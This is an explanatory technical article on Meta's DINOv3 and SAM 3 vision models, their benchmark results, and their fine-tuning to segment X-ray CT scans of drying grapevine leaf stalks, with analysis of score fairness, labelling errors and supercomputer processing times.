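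For all the scores in the table, the researchers froze the network and trained only a linear classifier, which calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a patch's vector. A high score therefore means the vectors already contained the information. In the same test, DINOv2 scored 0.495 and Google's SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned images, scored 0.427. The closest competitor, AM-RADIOv2.5, whose training drew on an earlier Segment Anything model, scored 0.530. With a much larger add-on of 927 million parameters, DINOv3 reached 0.630, matching the best published result at the time.

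DINOv3 was slightly worse at recognising whole images than Meta's Perception Encoder, which learned from captions. It scored 88.4% on ImageNet, against 89.3% for Perception Encoder. DINOv3's advantage is in its representations of individual image patches, which segmentation depends on.

### What SAM 3 does

The first two Segment Anything models, from 2023 and 2024, outlined whatever object a user clicked on or drew a box around, one object per prompt. SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) can still do this, and it adds a task called promptable concept segmentation. The user types a short noun phrase such as "striped cat", or draws a box around one example, and the model finds every instance in the image and gives each its own mask, a map of which pixels belong to that object. In videos of up to 30 seconds, it also keeps track of which object is which from frame to frame.

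The phrase has to be simple because SAM 3 does not handle long descriptions or questions that require reasoning, although a language model can break these down into simple phrases for it. Users can draw a box around an object that SAM 3 missed, as a positive example, or around one it wrongly included, as a negative example. In tests with simulated users, adding three boxes to the phrase raised the main accuracy score by 21.6 points out of 100. This is likely to matter for scientific images, where pointing at a structure is often easier than finding a phrase that the model responds to correctly.

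### From a phrase to separate masks

SAM 3 has about 850 million parameters, with 450 million in its image encoder, 300 million in its text encoder, and 100 million in the parts that find and follow objects. Both encoders come from a version of the Perception Encoder, which Meta first trained on 5.4 billion images paired with text, so that a picture of a cat and the word "cat" produce similar vectors.

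The software resizes each image to 1,008 by 1,008 pixels, and the image encoder turns it into 5,184 patch vectors. The text encoder turns the phrase into vectors, and another small network encodes any example boxes. More layers then use the prompt to update the image vectors, so the same picture yields different vectors for "cat" and "sofa".

The next component, the detector, starts with 200 learned vectors called object queries, each a slot for one possible object. Over six layers, the detector updates each query with information from the image and the other queries to predict a box and a score for how well the object matches the prompt. A final component combines the query with the image vectors to produce the mask. With the default 200 queries, one pass can return at most 200 objects. That is plenty for a photograph, but a single slice through a battery electrode could easily contain more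 particles.

Each query faces two problems that pull in different directions. To locate an object, it needs to concentrate on a small area. But to tell whether something is, say, a computer mouse, it helps to take in the whole scene. SAM 3 separates these with a presence token, one extra vector that is responsible only for whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. The score for query *i* is a product:

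*p*(query *i* matches) = *p*(query *i* matches | concept is present) × *p*(concept is present)

The bar means "given that", so each query only has to locate the object, assuming there is one. If the presence token gives a low probability, every score drops and the model returns nothing.

In a test on smaller training runs, the presence token raised the main score modestly, from 50.7 to 52.2. SAM 3 became better at detecting whether a concept was present and slightly worse at outlining it. The design also lets a user who already knows that the concept is in the picture set the presence probability to 1. A researcher counting vessels in a slice of stem would normally know this.

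For video, SAM 3 also uses a tracker. On each new frame, the tracker predicts where known objects have moved, based on a memory of how they looked in earlier frames. Meanwhile, the detector searches the frame from scratch. The software then pairs predictions and detections that overlap enough, and starts a new track for any detection left over. By default it waits 15 frames, about half a second of video, before showing a result, to discard objects that the detector found only briefly. A strong detection can also replace the tracker's mask, which stops small errors from building up. A CT volume is an ordered stack of images, so in principle the tracker could follow a vessel from slice to slice, although Meta trained it on ordinary video.

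The detector and tracker share the image encoder, so SAM 3 encodes each frame only once. On an Nvidia H200 processor, the model took 30 milliseconds to process an image with more than 100 objects. At that rate, 2,000 slices would take about a minute for one phrase, not counting loading and saving.

### The data engine

No existing dataset had enough labelled objects to train SAM 3, so Meta built what it calls a data engine, in which people and AI models share the labelling:

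1. A language model proposes noun phrases for an image.
2. The current version of SAM 3 draws masks for each phrase.
3. A checker accepts or rejects each mask.
4. A checker decides whether the masks cover every instance of the phrase.
5. People fix the cases that fail.

Meta trains the next version of SAM 3 on the new labels, and that version then makes better proposals. At first, people did all the checking. Meta then fine-tuned its Llama 3.2 model on their decisions so that it could take over both checks. The engine also collected "hard negatives", which are phrases for things that are absent from an image but that an earlier version of SAM 3 had drawn masks for anyway. Training on these made SAM 3 much better at returning no masks when an image didn't contain what the phrase described.

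The resulting high-quality set contains 5.2 million images, 4 million distinct phrases and 52 million masks. Meta added 1.4 billion masks that the engine produced without human involvement.

Carion and colleagues timed the process on food and drink photographs that the models had not trained on. A person took 90 seconds on average to label one phrase in one image by hand, and 23 seconds with the full engine. Most of the time saved was on phrases that matched nothing in the image, where the time fell from 71 seconds to 6. When the object was there, the time fell only from 236 seconds to 152. Drawing and correcting masks was still slow, even with a good model and ordinary photographs of food.

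### SAM 3's results at release

Meta's main test, SA-Co/Gold, covers seven types of images and phrases, with three people labelling every example. Its score combines two measurements:

cgF₁ = 100 × pmF₁ × IL_MCC

pmF₁ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the masks match when the object is present. It falls if the model misses objects or invents them. IL_MCC measures how reliably the model tells whether the object is in the image at all, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A model has to do well at both to get a high score.

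SAM 3 scored 54.1, about three-quarters of the human score of 72.8. The best competing system, a version of Google's OWLv2, scored 24.6. DINO-X, a detector from another research group that is unrelated to DINOv3, scored 21.3, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.0.

Meta bases its claim to have doubled the accuracy of existing systems on this test and others like it, and SAM 3's training data came from the same engine. SAM 3 was probably the best model of its kind when it came out, but its lead varies widely between tests and is smaller on those Meta did not design. LVIS is an older benchmark with a fixed list of object types. It is scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more objects with fewer false alarms. SAM 3 scored 48.5 for masks, against 38.5 for DINO-X, but the two were almost level for boxes, at 53.6 and 52.4.

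### One image through both models

Suppose a researcher has a grey-scale image of a slice through a plant stem, 1,024 pixels on a side. The ViT-L version of DINOv3 divides it into a grid of 64 by 64 patches and returns a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 4,096 patches. The researcher can use these vectors to compare parts of the image, because patches on two vessels should have similar vectors and a patch on the bark should have a different one. The vectors don't come with labels such as "vessel" or "bark", so someone has to mark up a few slices and train a classifier on the vectors. The classifier can then assign a class to every patch and, with some enlarging and smoothing, to every pixel.

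SAM 3 takes the same slice and a prompt, such as the phrase "round hole" or a box around one vessel. It returns a list of masks, each with a box and a score. Two vessels that touch should get separate masks, so the researcher can count and measure them. The model returns nothing for the rest of the slice, so labelling the bark takes another prompt.

A classifier on DINOv3's vectors labels the whole slice, but it produces semantic segmentation, so two touching vessels form a single region. Its boundaries can also be rough because each patch is 16 pixels wide. SAM 3 outlines individual objects with sharper edges, but only for the concept in the prompt. One simple way to combine them would be to give each SAM 3 mask the class that the DINOv3 classifier assigns to most of its pixels.

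Meta's July 2026 post divided the work along these lines, with SAM 3 tracing boundaries and DINOv3 identifying structures. This summary is fair if "DINOv3" includes the classifier and the labelled examples used to train it. Meta also trained a text encoder for ViT-L that lets a user name the classes without any labelled examples, but that combination scored only about 0.25 on ADE20k, less than half of ViT-L's score with a trained classifier. SAM 3 can also produce a single merged mask of everything that matches a phrase, so the two models' uses overlap somewhat, and a laboratory with only one or two classes to label might manage with SAM 3 alone.

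Meta built SAM 3 on the Perception Encoder instead of DINO. Carion and colleagues compared the Perception Encoder with the older DINOv2 in a shortened training run, and SAM 3 scored 43.2 with the Perception Encoder and 35.3 with DINOv2. Most of the gap came from the Perception Encoder's matching text encoder, which DINOv2 lacks. In the linear test on ADE20k, however, a larger version of the Perception Encoder scored 0.389, while DINOv3 scored 0.559. An encoder can evidently work well with phrases without having the most useful patch vectors, at least before further training.

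### Images far from the training data

Neither paper reports a test on X-ray CT scans. The closest evidence for DINOv3 comes from satellite images, where Siméoni and colleagues compared the standard model, trained on web images, with one trained from scratch on 493 million satellite images. The standard model did slightly better at segmentation, averaging 75.9 against 75.0 over six tasks such as mapping cashew plantations and tree crowns. It did worse at estimating tree height, with an average error of 2.17 metres against 2.02 for the satellite model in a test covering 87,000 square kilometres of France. Training on web images apparently works well enough for finding boundaries, but less well for measuring a physical quantity.

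This is only partly encouraging for segmentation at a beamline, because CT slices are less like web images than satellite pictures are. A satellite picture is still a colour photograph, with roads and trees that also appear in web images from other angles, while a CT slice has no colour, lighting or perspective. The alternative, training a new model on scientific images from scratch, would need a very large archive, which is presumably why SYNAPS-I wants data from more than 100 beamlines for its own foundation model.

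The SAM 3 paper reports that, without further training, the model struggles with specialised concepts such as medical terms, especially in unusual kinds of images such as thermal ones. Carion and colleagues note that recognising a concept in a new kind of image is harder than outlining an object the user has pointed to. They say scientists and others could apply the earlier SAM models widely because those models only had to outline objects. On a CT slice, clicking on a vessel will therefore probably work better than typing "xylem vessel".

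Fine-tuning greatly improves SAM 3's accuracy on specialised images. On RF100-VL, a collection of specialised image sets, many with technical labels, SAM 3 scored 15.2 in average precision without extra training. This was slightly below the 15.7 scored by Grounding DINO, a much smaller detector unrelated to Meta's DINO models. After fine-tuning on ten examples per category, SAM 3 improved somewhat more, reaching 36.5 compared with Grounding DINO's 33.7. These scores are for boxes, and accurate masks are harder to produce.

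Meta also tested whether SAM 3 could learn a new subject without human labels for it. The researchers removed food and drink from the training data, had SAM 3 and the AI checkers label new food images, and trained on the result. With enough images, this worked about as well as human labels, as long as half the training data was general. But food photographs are similar to other photographs, so the test doesn't show whether the checkers could judge masks on a CT slice. If they couldn't, the method would train SAM 3 on its own mistakes.

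### Later versions

Meta has since released SAM 3.1, which tracks many objects in video faster. The original model ran a separate tracking pass for each object, so following 64 objects in real time took eight H200 processors. According to Meta, SAM 3.1 processes all tracked objects together, using a shared memory named Object Multiplex in its model card. This would help the laboratories if they track structures through a stack of slices, but it should make little difference if they segment each slice separately. Meta's July 2026 post mentioned only SAM 3.

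SAM 3D is a companion model that Meta launched alongside SAM 3 in November 2025. According to Meta's *New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects* (2025), it lets users view a photographed scene from a new angle. It has no obvious use for CT, because CT scans are already three-dimensional.

There is no clear sign of a successor to DINOv3. But the rival systems in both papers date from 2025 or earlier, so the two models' rankings at release may no longer hold.

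## Training the two models to read grapevine scans

Meta trained neither SAM 3 nor DINOv3 to label plant tissue in X-ray scans, so the SYNAPS-I team fine-tuned both on scans of grapevine leaf stalks. The laboratories have published the scans, a set of expert labels and the accuracy figures that Meta left out of its July post.

### How drought blocks a vine's water supply

Evaporation from a plant's leaves pulls water up through its xylem vessels, which are dead, hollow tubes. In dry conditions the pull gets stronger, and a gas bubble can form in a vessel, causing a blockage called an embolism. A plant with enough blocked vessels weakens and eventually dies.

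The damage a drought does to a vine depends partly on how embolisms spread. Neighbouring vessels connect through pits, small gaps in their walls with a thin membrane across them. Water passes through the membrane easily, but gas gets through only when the pressure difference is large enough. *Xylem network connectivity and embolism spread in grapevine (Vitis vinifera L.)* (2021) reconstructed ten vessel networks from micro-CT scans of vine stems and simulated a drought in them. The network's layout alone could raise a stem's resistance to spreading embolisms by 40%, so a single bubble is unlikely to disable the whole network quickly.

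Grapevines are also very good at refilling vessels blocked by gas. In a 2016 study summarised by the Advanced Light Source, Knipfer and colleagues scanned short pieces of stem with no roots or leaves and found that the vessels still refilled, with water droplets coming out of the living cells around them. Biologists had previously assumed that pressure from the roots forced the gas out. A vessel that is empty in one scan may therefore be full in a later one, even in a cut piece of plant.

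Micro-CT suits this research because gas absorbs far less X-ray energy than water. In a typical slice, an empty vessel appears as a dark hole, while a full one is about as grey as the surrounding tissue. Researchers can therefore tell them apart without cutting the plant open, and can scan the same vessels again later.

Andrew McElrone, a plant scientist at the US Department of Agriculture and the University of California, Davis, co-wrote both the 2016 study and the SYNAPS-I study. According to the Advanced Light Source's *Wine water and x ray tomography*, his early scans at beamline 8.3.2 gave the first detailed view of how drought affects a grapevine's vessels. The team thus chose a problem McElrone already had experience with, at an instrument he knew well.

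### Fourteen scans of two leaf stalks

The scans are in TomoBank, a public archive of tomography data. Its *Grapevine Petiole* dataset contains 14 scans of two petioles, the stalks that join leaves to the stem. Meta's post called them "vine stems". The team scanned one petiole six times and the other eight times as the petioles dried out. Each pixel is 0.635 micrometres wide. If the slices are 2,560 pixels wide, like others from the same beamline, the field of view is about 1.6 millimetres across.

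The file names appear to include dates and times. If so, the team made all 14 scans on the afternoon of 21 February 2026, usually about five minutes apart, and each sequence lasted a little over half an hour. The scans show petioles drying quickly at the instrument, which may differ from what happens in a vine over weeks without rain.

Experts labelled 42 cross-sections, or three per scan if they spread the work evenly. They used eight classes:

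- background
- cortex, the outer tissue
- phloem, which carries sugars
- phloem fibres, the tough strands beside it
- water-filled xylem
- air-filled xylem
- water-filled pith, the soft tissue in the middle
- air-filled pith

They marked any other regions as "ignore".

Grey level alone cannot separate all of these. Dry vessels and air-filled pith are both dark because they contain air, and full vessels and water-filled pith are both grey. A person tells them apart by shape and position, and the software has to do the same.

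### Measuring the overlap

The study scores its labels by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the measure that Meta used for DINOv3. As an example, suppose a tissue really covers 100 pixels and the software marks 90, of which 80 are correct. The overlap is 80 pixels. The area that either region covers is 100 + 90 − 80 = 110 pixels, so

IoU = 80 / 110 ≈ 0.73

The score falls both for the 20 pixels that the software missed and for the 10 that it marked wrongly.

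The same edge error lowers IoU more for small structures than for large ones. If the software places the edge of a round vessel with a radius of 20 pixels one pixel too far inward all the way round, the IoU is (19/20)², or about 0.90. The same error on a vessel with a radius of 5 pixels gives (4/5)², or 0.64. A moderate score for small vessels may therefore mean that the software found them all but drew their edges slightly wrong.

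The mIoU gives every class equal weight, so a few dry vessels count as much as a large area of cortex. This is useful in a drought study, where the small classes matter most, but an average can also hide poor results on one class.

### Fine-tuning SAM 3

SAM 3 failed on the petiole slices without fine-tuning, according to *AI-Driven Scan-to-Discovery in 20 Minutes* (Chong, Abramov and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from all five SYNAPS-I laboratories. The failure is unsurprising, since Meta's own researchers had found that SAM 3 was weak on specialised concepts in unusual kinds of images. *XCT-SAM* (Hasan, Rahaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with the Segment Anything approach in CT scans of 3D-printed parts, where the defects are subtle irregularities that look nothing like the objects in ordinary photographs.

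The type of image seems to matter more than whether it shows a plant. *SYNTOM-SAM3* is a version of SAM 3 fine-tuned on synthetic images to outline parts of tomato plants. Its developers report that, on three sets of tomato images, the original model averaged an IoU of 0.53 for the fruit and the fine-tuned version averaged 0.66. The task and scoring differ from those in the grapevine study, but SAM 3 was clearly usable on tomatoes before fine-tuning.

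Chong and colleagues fine-tuned SAM 3 with two losses, or measures of error. One measured only how well the predicted bounding boxes (the rectangles around each object) matched the true ones. The other was a combined loss, which presumably also included errors in the masks.

A round vessel fills only about 79% of its bounding box, so a model could get every box right and still outline the vessels badly. A loss that includes the masks also penalises errors in the outline.

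The model trained with the combined loss generally found more vessels in the test slices. Chong and colleagues show this with example images but give no counts in their supplement, so the size of the improvement is unclear. All versions of SAM 3 had trouble telling phloem fibres from full vessels because the two look alike in the scans.

The team preferred the combined loss even though some of the extra detections were false, because a later step can delete a false vessel but cannot restore one that SAM 3 never found. This works only if the false vessels can be reliably recognised.

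Chong and colleagues also tested Cellpose-SAM, a model for outlining cells in microscope images that builds on the original Segment Anything Model. Cellpose models predict the direction from each pixel to the centre of its cell, and discard a mask if these directions fit its shape too poorly. Turning this check off keeps as many cells as possible. The fine-tuned version found more vessels and fewer artefacts than the original, whether the check was on or off. The supplement doesn't directly compare fine-tuned Cellpose-SAM with fine-tuned SAM 3, so it doesn't explain why the team chose Meta's model for this step.

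### DINOv3-Seg

The team added a module to DINOv3 that turns its patch vectors into a map of tissue classes, and called the result DINOv3-Seg.

The team tried the ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L sizes of DINOv3. It also trained a version of ViT-L in two stages, first on Cityscapes, a public set of labelled street scenes, and then on the petiole scans.

Training on street scenes before plant tissue probably helped because a new module has to learn both how to turn patch vectors into clean regions and which regions are which tissue. It can learn some of the first from any well-labelled images, and then learn the second from the few expert-labelled petiole slices. Chong and colleagues do not test this explanation in the supplement.

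They trained DINOv3-Seg for two versions of the task. The six-class version treats all xylem vessels as one class, while the seven-class version separates full vessels from dry ones. The drought study's results depend on the seven-class version, because a six-class map can show where the vessels are but not which ones have stopped carrying water.

### Combining the two outputs

SAM 3 and DINOv3-Seg process the scan separately, and another program combines their results. SAM 3 outlines many possible vessels individually. DINOv3-Seg produces a class map of the whole slice, which the program uses to remove false vessels.

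The supplement does not give the exact rule. A simple one would keep a mask only if most of its pixels fall in a vessel class on the map. Under that rule, if SAM 3 outlined a round object of 400 pixels and DINOv3-Seg labelled 350 of them as phloem fibre, the program would delete the object. If the 350 pixels were labelled as water-filled xylem instead, the program would keep the object and could count it as a full vessel.

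DINOv3-Seg takes the surrounding tissue into account, which helps because phloem fibres and xylem vessels lie in different parts of the petiole. However, if DINOv3-Seg also labels a fibre as a full vessel, the filter keeps the false detection, and if it labels a real vessel as a fibre, the filter deletes SAM 3's correct detection.

### The scores

The supplement gives these mIoU scores for the petiole scans:

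| Model | Marked as fine-tuned on the team's scans | Six classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-Seg, with Cityscapes first | Yes | 0.8189 | 0.8033 |
| DINOv3-Seg | Yes | 0.8085 | 0.7739 |
| SAM 3 | No | 0.0719 | 0.0646 |
| Mask2Former | No | 0.0491 | 0.0588 |
| EoMT | No | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Cellpose-SAM | No | no score | no score |

DINOv3-Seg's best scores, 0.82 with six classes and 0.80 with seven, are good for a task with so few labelled slices. Training on Cityscapes first apparently helped more on the harder seven-class task, adding 0.03 to the score compared with 0.01 for six classes, but the supplement does not show how much scores vary between training runs.

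Since mIoU is an average, a score of 0.80 could in principle include a very poor score for dry vessels. If the other six classes each scored 0.90 and dry vessels scored 0.20, the average would still be 0.80. The supplement has no scores for individual classes, but the two averages together suggest that dry vessels scored better than this. Multiplying each average by its number of classes gives totals of about 4.91 and 5.62, a difference of 0.71. If the other five classes scored the same in both versions and the merged vessel class scored 0.85, the two separate vessel classes would total 1.56, an average of 0.78. This is only a rough estimate, because the team trained the two versions separately and the other scores could have changed.

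The scores in the table are for class maps. The supplement has no score for SAM 3 after fine-tuning, or for the vessels a biologist would count, which are those that remain after the program combines the two models' outputs. The 0.82 therefore measures only DINOv3-Seg's performance, not the accuracy of the whole system.

### Whether the rival models had a fair chance

The comparison that shows DINOv3-Seg beating its rivals by a factor of more than ten is fair only if the rivals were also trained on petiole scans, and they probably were not. Chong and colleagues mark only the two DINOv3-Seg rows as fine-tuned on their data and do not say whether the other models were.

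The scores suggest that neither model was trained on petiole slices. Mask2Former and EoMT are general segmentation networks, which normally come with the classes of the datasets they were trained on, such as "person" or "car". Without further training, such a network cannot label anything as "phloem", which would explain EoMT's score of exactly zero. That score would be very strange for a model trained on petiole slices.

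*From Reconstruction to Interpretation*, a paper from the same beamline that shares four of its seven authors with the grapevine study, describes a model that combines EoMT with DINOv2 and was trained on 20 labelled slices of rock and metal. The model scored 0.978 out of 1 on macro F1, another measure of overlap, which is averaged over the classes. EoMT can evidently learn to segment CT slices from a small number of examples, though this doesn't prove anything about the zero in the table, because petioles are different from rock and metal.

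SAM 3's score of 0.07 most likely belongs to the original model, which Chong and colleagues had already found to fail. With six classes, a program that labelled every pixel as background would also score 0.07 if background covered 43% of the slice. The test was also a poor fit for SAM 3, which does not label whole slices. If the team prompted it only for vessels, it could have scored no more than one-sixth, or 0.17, even with perfect outlines.

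The table shows that general models are useless for this task until someone trains them on similar scans, but not that DINOv3 is a better starting point than the alternatives. To show that, the team would have had to train a conventional network, such as a U-Net, on the same petiole slices and test it in the same way.

*From Reconstruction to Interpretation* comes closer to a fair test because it compares three networks trained on the same slices. A U-Net with a modern convolutional design scored 0.992, another convolutional network 0.991, and the DINOv2 model 0.978. The researchers suggest that DINOv2 lost some fine detail when it divided the images into patches. Their classes were mostly levels of brightness, such as "light grey" and "dark grey", so the task did little to test DINOv2's ability to use context. A DINO model might well have the advantage on petioles, where two tissues can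 be equally grey, but this still has to be tested. Anyone can now do so with the public dataset.

### Labelling with less human help

The main drawback of the grapevine method is that it needs expert labels, since another kind of sample would probably need its own set. Several groups have tried to reduce or avoid this labeling.

*From Reconstruction to Interpretation* describes a single model designed to work on new samples straight away. The user does not have to label anything or write a prompt. The team labelled 25 slices from five scans of rocks and aluminium alloys, using 20 for training and five for testing. The six classes are general enough to apply to most materials: background, sample, bright, light grey, dark grey and porosity. During training, the team varied the contrast at random so that the model would cope with scans from other instruments.

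Its F1 score of 0.992 is not comparable to DINOv3-Seg's IoU of 0.80. F1 is higher than IoU for the same partial overlap. In the earlier example with an overlap of 80 pixels, F1 would be 0.84 instead of 0.73. Brightness classes are also easier to identify than tissue types. Each test slice came from the same scan as four of the training slices, so the score doesn't measure how well the model handles a new material. The researchers judged other samples by eye.

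On one slice of basalt, the traditional method of thresholding by hand (choosing brightness limits for each class) scored 0.67, and the model scored 0.94. For pores, thresholding scored 0.18 and the model scored 0.85. A botanist could use the model during an experiment to check quickly whether a petiole scan was sharp, but the model has no class for xylem.

Yunker, Kenesei and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation in Synchrotron Computed Tomography with Self-Correcting Pseudo Labels*, did without human labels for training altogether. Their method, developed at Argonne, has three stages:

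1. A program sorts pixels into groups of similar brightness and treats each group as a class. These are the pseudo labels.
2. A neural network trains on the pseudo labels.
3. Two copies of the network continue training together. The teacher labels lightly altered images, and the student learns to give the same labels when the brightness and contrast change much more. The teacher is a running average of the student, as in DINOv3's training.

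The third stage is meant to stop the network relying on brightness alone. On a crystal of sodium manganese oxide, it raised the mIoU from 0.46 to 0.54, measured on 15 test slices that the team labelled by hand. A plain U-Net variant did best. Several networks with more elaborate designs got much worse in the third stage. One of them, SegFormer, fell from 0.47 to 0.18 because it began to label the whole crystal as one class.

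The method was sensitive to its settings. When the second stage ran for 300 passes through the data instead of 200, the final score dropped from 0.54 to 0.41. Yunker and colleagues seem to have chosen the settings based on results from the same 15 slices, so 0.54 is probably a little too high. They judged the results on two other samples by eye. The method worked well on grains of sand, but in a ceramic block it merged the crack the experiment was about with nearby streaks that were scan artefacts.

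It would probably do poorly on petioles too, because it starts by grouping by brightness, which would put dry vessels and air-filled pith in the same group. The later stages would then have to separate them without any example of the difference. A small number of expert labels seems well worth the effort here.

Yunker and colleagues considered adapting the original Segment Anything Model but decided against it, partly because a successful medical version had needed more than 1.5 million pairs of images and masks, and nobody has that many for synchrotron scans. The grapevine study suggests they were too pessimistic, at least for a single type of sample. If the SYNAPS-I team used only the 42 public cross-sections as labels, it managed with a tiny fraction of that number. A model for every kind of synchrotron sample might still need a very large set.

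Another option is to borrow labels from easier scans. *Leveraging Modified Ex Situ Tomography Data for Segmentation* describes altering scans made outside the experiment (*ex situ*) to train a network to label scans made during it (*in situ*), which are usually noisier because they have to be quick. According to Yunker and colleagues, the method was as reliable as human labelling. A botanist could in principle do something similar by labelling a few slow, clean scans of a petiole before the drying starts.

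### New stalks, plants and instruments

All the public grapevine scans come from two petioles, so there is very little evidence of how well DINOv3-Seg would work on a third. The supplement does not describe how the team divided the labelled slices between training and testing. Each sequence of scans shows the same vessels several times. If slices from one petiole were in both sets, the software was partly tested on vessels it had trained on, and 0.80 would overstate its accuracy on a new plant. Training on one petiole and testing on the other would avoid this.

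Scans of other species could be harder to read because vessels vary in size and arrangement between species. Conifers have no vessels and carry water through much narrower cells called tracheids. The team would probably need new labels for each major type of plant, although a model that already works on grapevines might need fewer than one trained from scratch.

A different beamline could also lower the accuracy, since the 14 scans share one instrument and the same listed settings. *Leveraging Modified Ex Situ Tomography Data for Segmentation* notes that synchrotron scans can contain rings, motion blur, extra noise and "cupping", a false change in brightness between a sample's edge and centre. Cupping is a particular risk for this study because brightness is the main sign of whether a vessel is full.

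The supplement has no results for batteries or other materials, and the project's tests on microelectronics concerned ptychography. Other researchers are adapting general vision models to one material at a time. *Data-efficient crack quantification in lithium-ion cathodes using foundation model transfer* (2026) covers battery electrodes. *SAMamba3D* (2026) covers fluids in porous rock, and combines the original Segment Anything Model with a network that takes in the scan as a volume. The paper describes large differences between datasets as normal in the field, and getting a model to work on more than one dataset as a central challenge. The SYNAPS-I team will probably face the same difficulty.

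### When a wrong label changes the biology

A botanist can't judge from an mIoU of 0.80 how far to trust a conclusion about drought, because some errors matter much more than others. Labelling a full vessel as dry could change the results, but a slightly misplaced boundary between cortex and phloem would hardly change them.

The simulations in *Xylem network connectivity and embolism spread in grapevine (Vitis vinifera L.)* were most sensitive to how easily gas gets through the pit membranes and to the number and location of vessels blocked at the start. Labelling errors also have their largest effect at the start, when few vessels are dry. If a petiole has 200 vessels and four are dry in the first scan, software that wrongly labels 3% of the 196 full vessels as dry adds about six false embolisms, raising the count from four to ten. Later, when 100 vessels are dry, the same error rate adds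 only three. A simulation that starts from the software's labels could therefore be badly wrong even if the labelling model has a low overall error rate.

Phloem fibres cause a different error. If the software counts them as full vessels, the drought looks milder than it was. For example, if a petiole has 100 real vessels, 30 of them dry, and the software also counts 20 fibres as full vessels, the dry share appears to be 25% instead of 30%.

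The accuracy of the outlines also matters when researchers estimate how much water a petiole can carry. In the standard formula for slow flow through a tube, flow is proportional to the fourth power of the radius. An outline that is 5% too narrow still has an IoU of 0.90, but the estimated flow through that vessel is about 19% too low. If the software makes the same error on every vessel, the error largely cancels out when researchers compare one scan with the next, but it would distort a comparison between plants measured in different ways.

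Repeated scans can reveal some mistakes. If a vessel appears to go from full to dry and back to full within 15 minutes, the software could flag the suspicious change for an expert. It should not correct the label automatically, because grapevines do refill their vessels. A more direct test would be for an expert to count the full and dry vessels in a few scans that the models had not trained on, then run the same drought simulation with the expert's counts and the models' counts to see whether the conclusions differ.

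## From the X-ray scan to a labelled volume in about 15 minutes

Once a scan of a grapevine leaf stalk leaves the beamline, the SYNAPS-I software takes about nine minutes to reconstruct and label it. Meta's figure of 15 minutes is believable because it leaves some time for scanning and waiting. Meta's comparison with a month of expert annotation is harder to defend, because plant scientists had been automating this kind of work for more than a decade.

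### From the beamline to the supercomputers

The project builds on a system the ALS already had. *Accelerating Advanced Light Source Science Through Multi-Facility HPC Workflows* (Abramov, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works at beamline 8.3.2, where the team later scanned the grapevines.

A typical scan there takes about three minutes and produces 20 to 30 gigabytes of raw images. When the file is complete, a program called Prefect, which runs the later steps in order, starts copying it to NERSC in Berkeley and to Argonne's computing centre in Illinois. A transfer service called Globus moves the data over ESnet, DOE's research network. Each supercomputer then reconstructs the volume and sends it back to a server at the beamline. Visiting scientists can open the volume in a web browser and never have to log in to a supercomputer. The ALS team has also shown such volumes on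 Meta's Quest 3 headsets.

A second, much faster route gives only a preview. The detector's images go straight to NERSC while the sample is still turning, and four GPUs reconstruct the volume in seven or eight seconds. Three slices reach the scientist's screen within ten seconds of the end of the scan. The slices have no labels, but they should make a blurred or badly aligned scan obvious.

This was already a big improvement. One beamline user recalled waiting 45 minutes to save a scan and another hour to get back a single slice.

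In 2025, the full-quality route still took a median of about 28 minutes through NERSC and 19 minutes through Argonne, measured over 100 successful runs that included no labelling. To deliver labels in 15 or 20 minutes, SYNAPS-I had to speed up the existing steps as well as add new ones. It did so partly by using more machines. The 2025 system reconstructed each scan on one node (a single computer within the supercomputer) at NERSC, while the grapevine runs used 16. The grapevine files were also smaller than usual, at 1.6 to 15 gigabytes.

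### Nine minutes of computing

Chong and colleagues timed every stage on 15 grapevine datasets, one more than the public archive contains. They ran each dataset four times at both sites, so most of the timings must come from stored scans rather than a live experiment. The machines are Perlmutter at NERSC and Polaris at Argonne. A GPU node on either machine has four Nvidia A100 chips, while a CPU node has only ordinary processors.

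| Stage | Nodes at NERSC | Mean minutes | Nodes at Argonne | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from the beamline | | 0.3 | | 0.4 |
| Reconstruction | 16 CPU | 0.3 | 8 CPU | 0.7 |
| SAM 3 | 32 GPU | 7.2 | 4 GPU | 6.5 |
| DINOv3-Seg | 8 GPU | 5.2 | 4 GPU | 2.2 |
| Combining the results | 4 CPU | 1.5 | 2 CPU | 1.1 |

SAM 3 and DINOv3-Seg start from the same reconstructed volume and run at the same time on separate nodes. The last stage has to wait for both, so only the slower one adds to the total. On average that is SAM 3:

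- NERSC: 0.3 + 0.3 + 7.2 + 1.5 = 9.3 minutes
- Argonne: 0.4 + 0.7 + 6.5 + 1.1 = 8.7 minutes

The true averages may be slightly higher, because DINOv3-Seg could have been the slower of the two in some runs.

SAM 3 accounts for about three-quarters of the time at both sites. Its run times varied much more at Argonne, with a standard deviation of 4.6 minutes compared with 1.8 at NERSC. One would expect this because Argonne ran it on only 16 chips, so a large file makes a bigger difference. Argonne was faster on several of the smaller scans, but NERSC handled the largest better. A typical scan from this beamline is larger than any of the 15, so ordinary use will probably take longer than nine minutes.

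SAM 3 took 7.2 minutes on 128 chips at NERSC, or about 15 chip-hours per scan. At Argonne it took 6.5 minutes on 16 chips of the same type, or 1.7 chip-hours, for the same datasets. Chong and colleagues do not explain this surprising difference in their supplement. Since the work was the same, the NERSC chips were probably idle for much of the time, perhaps while software started or files loaded. The Argonne figures are therefore the better guide to the hardware another laboratory would need for its own version.

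### Why the published totals differ

The three published totals for roughly the same job are eight, 15 and 20 minutes. The timings probably have different start and end points.

The shortest comes from *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads* (2026), an editorial written at the ALS for the crystallography journal *IUCrJ*. The caption to an image of grapevine vessels gives about eight minutes for segmentation. That fits the stage times well, because SAM 3 and the combining step together take 8.7 minutes at NERSC and 7.6 at Argonne. But the editorial came out before the supplement, so its figure may come from an earlier version of the software.

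Meta's 15 minutes is a "total turnaround" that ends when the scientist receives the labelled volume. The title of Chong and colleagues' study, *AI-Driven Scan-to-Discovery in 20 Minutes*, suggests that their 20 minutes begins with the scan.

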